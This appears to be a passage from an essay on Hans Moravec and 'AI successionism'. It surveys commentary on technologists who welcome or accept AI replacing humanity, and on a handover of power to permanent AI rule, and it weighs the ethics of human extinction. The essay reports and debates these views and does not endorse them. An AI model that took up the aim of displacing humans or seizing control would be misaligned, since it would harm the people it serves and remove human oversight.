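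Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) gave the word "successionist" a wide audience. Its writer, Sigal Samuel, had attended a symposium on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. A newsletter version, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. Samuel defines successionists as people who think it wrong even to align AIs with human values, since the AIs may become our moral superiors. Moravec doesn't fit this definition well, because he wanted human law built into the machines on Earth.

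Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" is too narrow. Many technologists reject replacement by separate AIs but still want their own uploaded or enhanced selves to replace the biological species. A technology host quoted in The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) told his dinner guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. The difference between the two kinds of replacement may not matter much to someone who wants ordinary people to continue. Moravec supported both kinds and thought competition would eventually erase the distinction.

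In October 2026 Musk, whom Page had once accused of favouring humans, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main program. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading, although Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to humans afterwards.

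Other people in the industry expect AI to take control but don't want it to. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who thought permanent rule by a benevolent AI was the only future left. He told Teslo that he didn't prefer this future, but that it was better than everyone dying. Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo puts support for such a handover at 30 to 40% of the AI safety community. This can only be a rough guess, because Teslo had lived in San Francisco for just three weeks. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports a handover, but Williams thinks his writings suggest otherwise.

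People could live well under an AI government forever, so handing over power to AI isn't the same as being replaced by it. But they would give up the human monopoly on votes at the start, which is what Moravec tried hardest to keep in his plan.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views spread because thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and the pain goes away if replacement seems desirable, heroic or inevitable. Moravec described it in all three ways, so his books would suit a reader looking for relief. The explanation is less convincing for his own motives, since he was enthusiastic in the 1970s, when hardly anyone was distressed about AI. Even if these views spread because they are comforting, that doesn't show they are false.

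### An opponent who accepts the forecast

Writers on AI risk can argue with Moravec directly about whether human extinction could be acceptable, because he concedes nearly everything that most AI optimists deny. Those optimists expect machines to remain tools, new jobs to appear, or governments to keep control, so a critic has to argue about economics and engineering before reaching the ethics. Moravec thought displacement likely, explained how it could happen without malice, admitted that the safeguards would eventually fail, and still approved.

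The dispute is still partly about facts, since people disagree about whether the machines would be conscious and whether they would keep anything we value. Suppose Moravec's hopes on both questions came true, so that the heirs were conscious and loved music and each other, and the last humans died peacefully of old age. His critics would then disagree with each other. Yudkowsky does not insist that the future belong to beings with human bodies, so he might find much to like in this one. Someone who thinks humanity should continue for its own sake would still object.

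In the 2026 interview, as Huxiu reports it, Moravec recalled a debate in Germany with Joseph Weizenbaum, who told the audience that Moravec was talking about the genocide of biological humans. The audience sided with Weizenbaum. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever. This does not answer the charge, since no person lasts forever either and we still punish murder. His retirement plan was a better answer, though it would not have applied to the machines he expected to return from space.
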